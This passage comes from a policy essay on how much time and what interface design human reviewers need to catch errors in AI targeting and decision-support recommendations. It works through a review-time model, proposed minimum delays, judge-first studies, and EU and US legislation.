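The error rate may change. In early tests, the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the time in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Suppose a different system is wrong once in 1,000 cases on most days, but one day in 20 a faulty data feed raises this to one in ten. With the other values unchanged, the best review time is zero on a normal day and 204 seconds on a bad one. If nobody can tell which kind of day it is, the best fixed review time is about 35 seconds. An organisation that planned only for normal days would skip review, so it would have no reviewers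 to notice that the feed had failed.

The formula also treats each decision separately, although one fault can affect hundreds. Suppose a wrong map reference affects 500 recommendations and ten people each review one of them for 20 seconds. Each has about a 26 per cent chance of noticing the error, so if they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. If that person can stop all 500, the short reviews are worth far more than the formula implies. But someone must look for a common cause instead of correcting a single case, and the records reviewers see must show some sign of the error.

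The person who chooses *L* may not be the one who suffers from a missed error. If an organisation values the harm at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the formula gives a review time of zero.

Some duties aren't costs to weigh against delay. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, even if a quicker strike would be worth more on paper. One way to respect such a duty is to require a minimum detection rate, *r*, and calculate the shortest review that achieves it:

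shortest time = τ × ln(q ÷ (q − r))

With the same values, reviewers need 132 seconds to detect 80 per cent of errors, which is longer than the 108 seconds that minimises cost. They cannot detect 95 per cent however long they take, because only 90 per cent of the errors are visible. To meet that standard, the organisation would have to give them better evidence.

### A five-second minimum

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the lethal attack that follows. The rule would not cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells or mortar rounds, some of which have to react within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need, or require a longer delay where an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are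 nearby or the type of target is ambiguous.

The author, Jacqueline Viteznik, bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For an upper bound, she cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder to identify forces in combat.

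Neither comparison closely matches target review. A driver looks directly at the road, while someone reviewing a target may need to open a file or compare two images. The combat research concerns old position data, which is a different problem from giving a person ten seconds to think while the data stay current.

In the search model, with τ at 60 seconds, a five-second review catches 7 per cent of errors. Five seconds might be enough to notice a target marker on a friendly base, but not to find out when someone last verified a building's use. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described would have passed the test easily.

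The proposed minimum also applies to elapsed time, and the reviewer may be doing something else during it. If ten recommendations arrive together, the reviewer could approve all ten after five seconds, having spent an average of half a second on each. The rule would still prevent instant approval, and Viteznik presents it only as a minimum. But it would protect review much better if it also limited how many recommendations one person could have open at once.

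### More time for errors that no one can undo

A single minimum review time gives the same protection to a minor decision and a fatal one. An organisation can instead sort decisions by urgency and by whether it can reverse a mistake. The table keeps *p* at 2 per cent, *q* at 0.9 and τ at 60 seconds. It sets *L* at 1,000 for reversible errors and 100,000 for irreversible ones, and the cost of delay at 0.5 or 50 a second, depending on urgency.

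| | Delay costs little | Delay costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the error** | No review first; check a sample afterwards | Act automatically and reverse mistakes |
| **People can't undo the error** | Review for about four minutes | No time for review; set strict limits in advance |

The bottom-right cell is the most dangerous, because following the formula means no review even though a mistake could be catastrophic. People still have to decide beforehand when to switch the system on, what it may act against and when it must stop. An organisation should also check that each decision belongs in this cell, since a strike on a building isn't urgent just because the building is on the same list as a missile launcher.

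Two of the US Senate bills that Just Security compares use related ideas. One, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would categorise AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life. The other, from Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review.

Spending more time on uncertain cases than on others can reduce total review time if the software can identify the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, and the software marks 100 recommendations as uncertain, including 10 of the errors. With the original costs, reviewers should spend 204 seconds on each uncertain case and 72 on each of the others. They would catch 15 errors, the same number as if they spent 108 seconds on every case, but take about a fifth less time. However, software working from an old record may fail to mark a wrong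 recommendation as uncertain, so the remaining cases still need some review.

A cap on decisions per reviewer protects the review time calculated above. A person who takes 108 seconds over each case and spends 80 per cent of the hour reviewing can handle about 27 cases an hour, so a team making 1,000 decisions an hour would need 38 such people. The organisation also has to decide what happens to cases above the cap. A decision about a fixed military target can usually wait, but a patient with suspected sepsis needs a prompt one, so a hospital would need another reviewer on call. If the software let the extra cases through without review, the cap would reduce the number of reviews without making the process safer.

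Caps won't work if managers reward people for volume. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite anonymous Israeli sources who said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they generated. Amoroso and his co-authors call the resulting lack of time "induced", because commanders created it, and contrast it with the inherent lack of time in nuclear early warning, where a missile can land less than 30 minutes after launch.

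### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The order in which people see information can matter as much as the time they have. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people online to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its answer and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three interfaces meant to make them think first, in which they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

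The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs. The three slower interfaces did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate answer | Slower interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
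| Rated the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The slower interfaces reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. On the whole task, though, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26 per cent of the time with the slower interfaces and 30 per cent with immediate answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

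The 30-second wait comes *before* people see the AI's answer, unlike the wait in the invented design described earlier that locks the "accept" button. People can use the time to form their own view and then compare it with the AI's. Under the proposed five-second minimum, the reviewer would see the recommendation first.

People also found the slower interfaces more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on which version doctors liked could therefore end up with the one where they make the most mistakes when the AI is wrong.

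The extra time can be modest. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, answering first added 14 seconds and cut overreliance by 15 percentage points. With the costs used above, those 14 seconds cost 7 per decision, while catching another 15 per cent of errors saves 30. This assumes the benefit would be as large with an AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but the AI in the experiment gave poor advice 40 per cent of the time. Without timers, answering first took three seconds longer but made less difference.

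Software could save time by using the slower order only for people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's overreliance on the AI in the first half of a session predicted their overreliance in the second half. But switching between designs may increase overreliance. Without time pressure, people who were shown advice sometimes first, sometimes second and sometimes not at all were more likely to follow poor advice shown first than people who always saw advice first.

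Seeing advice first may also stop people from admitting doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, the second figure rose only to 7 per cent. A hospital or military unit that relies on reviewers to pass difficult cases to someone with more time should ask reviewers whether they are sure before showing them the AI's answer.

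Software can also prompt people to look for faults in the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. According to the paper, too much disruption can also increase mental effort and make people perform worse, so designers should test a prompt before adding it to every decision.

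### If an adversary will not wait

The strongest objection to protecting review time is that an enemy may attack too quickly to allow it. Incoming missiles leave some defences only seconds to respond. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that if an attacker's software finds and exploits a weakness within minutes, a defender who waits for someone to review each repair may lose the network first.

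The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and is projected to fall below a minute by 2028. A ten-minute review takes less than 1 per cent of a day and 17 per cent of an hour, but would be far too slow if attacks came within a minute. So the objection is weak where defenders still have a day, but will become much stronger if the projection is right.

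One reply is that a review too short to catch anything should not count as protection. The article points out that rubber-stamping slows the defender without making the decision safer. It recommends that armed forces either give reviewers enough time, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly. An organisation that chose the second course would at least know that its safety depended on testing and limits.

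Another reply is that speed in one task doesn't justify speed in all of them. Patching an isolated computer has limited effects, and staff can usually remove the patch. The article accepts that an autonomous strike is a different kind of decision, and says people should still make most decisions in planning, intelligence and logistics. A military could let software patch isolated machines within seconds and still take several minutes to review a building as a target.

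Errors by fast defensive systems can also be fatal. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. Viteznik says the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. An exemption for defensive systems should therefore depend on what they are shooting at. Viteznik's exemption covers incoming munitions, which have nobody on board. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) exempts all missile defence systems, which could include those that also fire at aircraft, such as Patriot.

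Acting fast on a false alarm of a nuclear attack could start a war. Some proponents of AI in nuclear warning want it to detect launches sooner so that leaders have longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to check the AI's answer, which could use up the time saved. If the warning came three minutes earlier but took four minutes to check, leaders would have one minute less to decide.

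### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to override the system's output, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must also match the level of risk, which fits the idea of giving more time to more serious decisions. But the article sets no minimum review time or detection rate, so a company could give reviewers an override button without showing that they use it when they should.

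These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have covered a military targeting system even without the delay.

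US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't define them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put more detail into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. After a mistake, investigators could use these records to work out how a target reached the list, which outsiders still can't do for Minab.

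None of the Senate bills that Just Security examined specifies how much time reviewers need. The House bill would instead require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This could catch errors that reviewers would miss however long they studied the AI's output, although a check against the same database the AI used could repeat an outdated entry.

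Much of this legislation grew out of concern about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Campaigners against them have long called for "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person pressing a button without understanding the decision. Amoroso and colleagues argue that this standard should also apply to decision-support systems. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* to require meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

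Amoroso and colleagues require that people be able to check what the AI claims to have detected, form an informed judgement about its advice, consider the likely effects and reject the advice if necessary. They want systems to slow down at high-stakes points, commanders to assign responsibility clearly, and training to teach scepticism. Responsibility matters because a reviewer may be blamed personally for wrongly overriding the AI but can blame the machine after wrongly accepting its advice. That reviewer may approve a doubtful target even with plenty of time.

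This standard doesn't include a number either, but a government could test part of it by requiring reviewers to meet a minimum detection rate on errors written by an independent team. Inspectors could check a minimum review time more easily, since the log already records times, but a reviewer can comply with it by waiting. A required detection rate would leave each unit free to meet it with more time, better evidence or clearer screens.

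Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, partly because a country that slows down alone may fear falling behind. They acknowledge that relations between the major powers make a treaty unlikely soon, and suggest that states start by writing the standard into their own military manuals.
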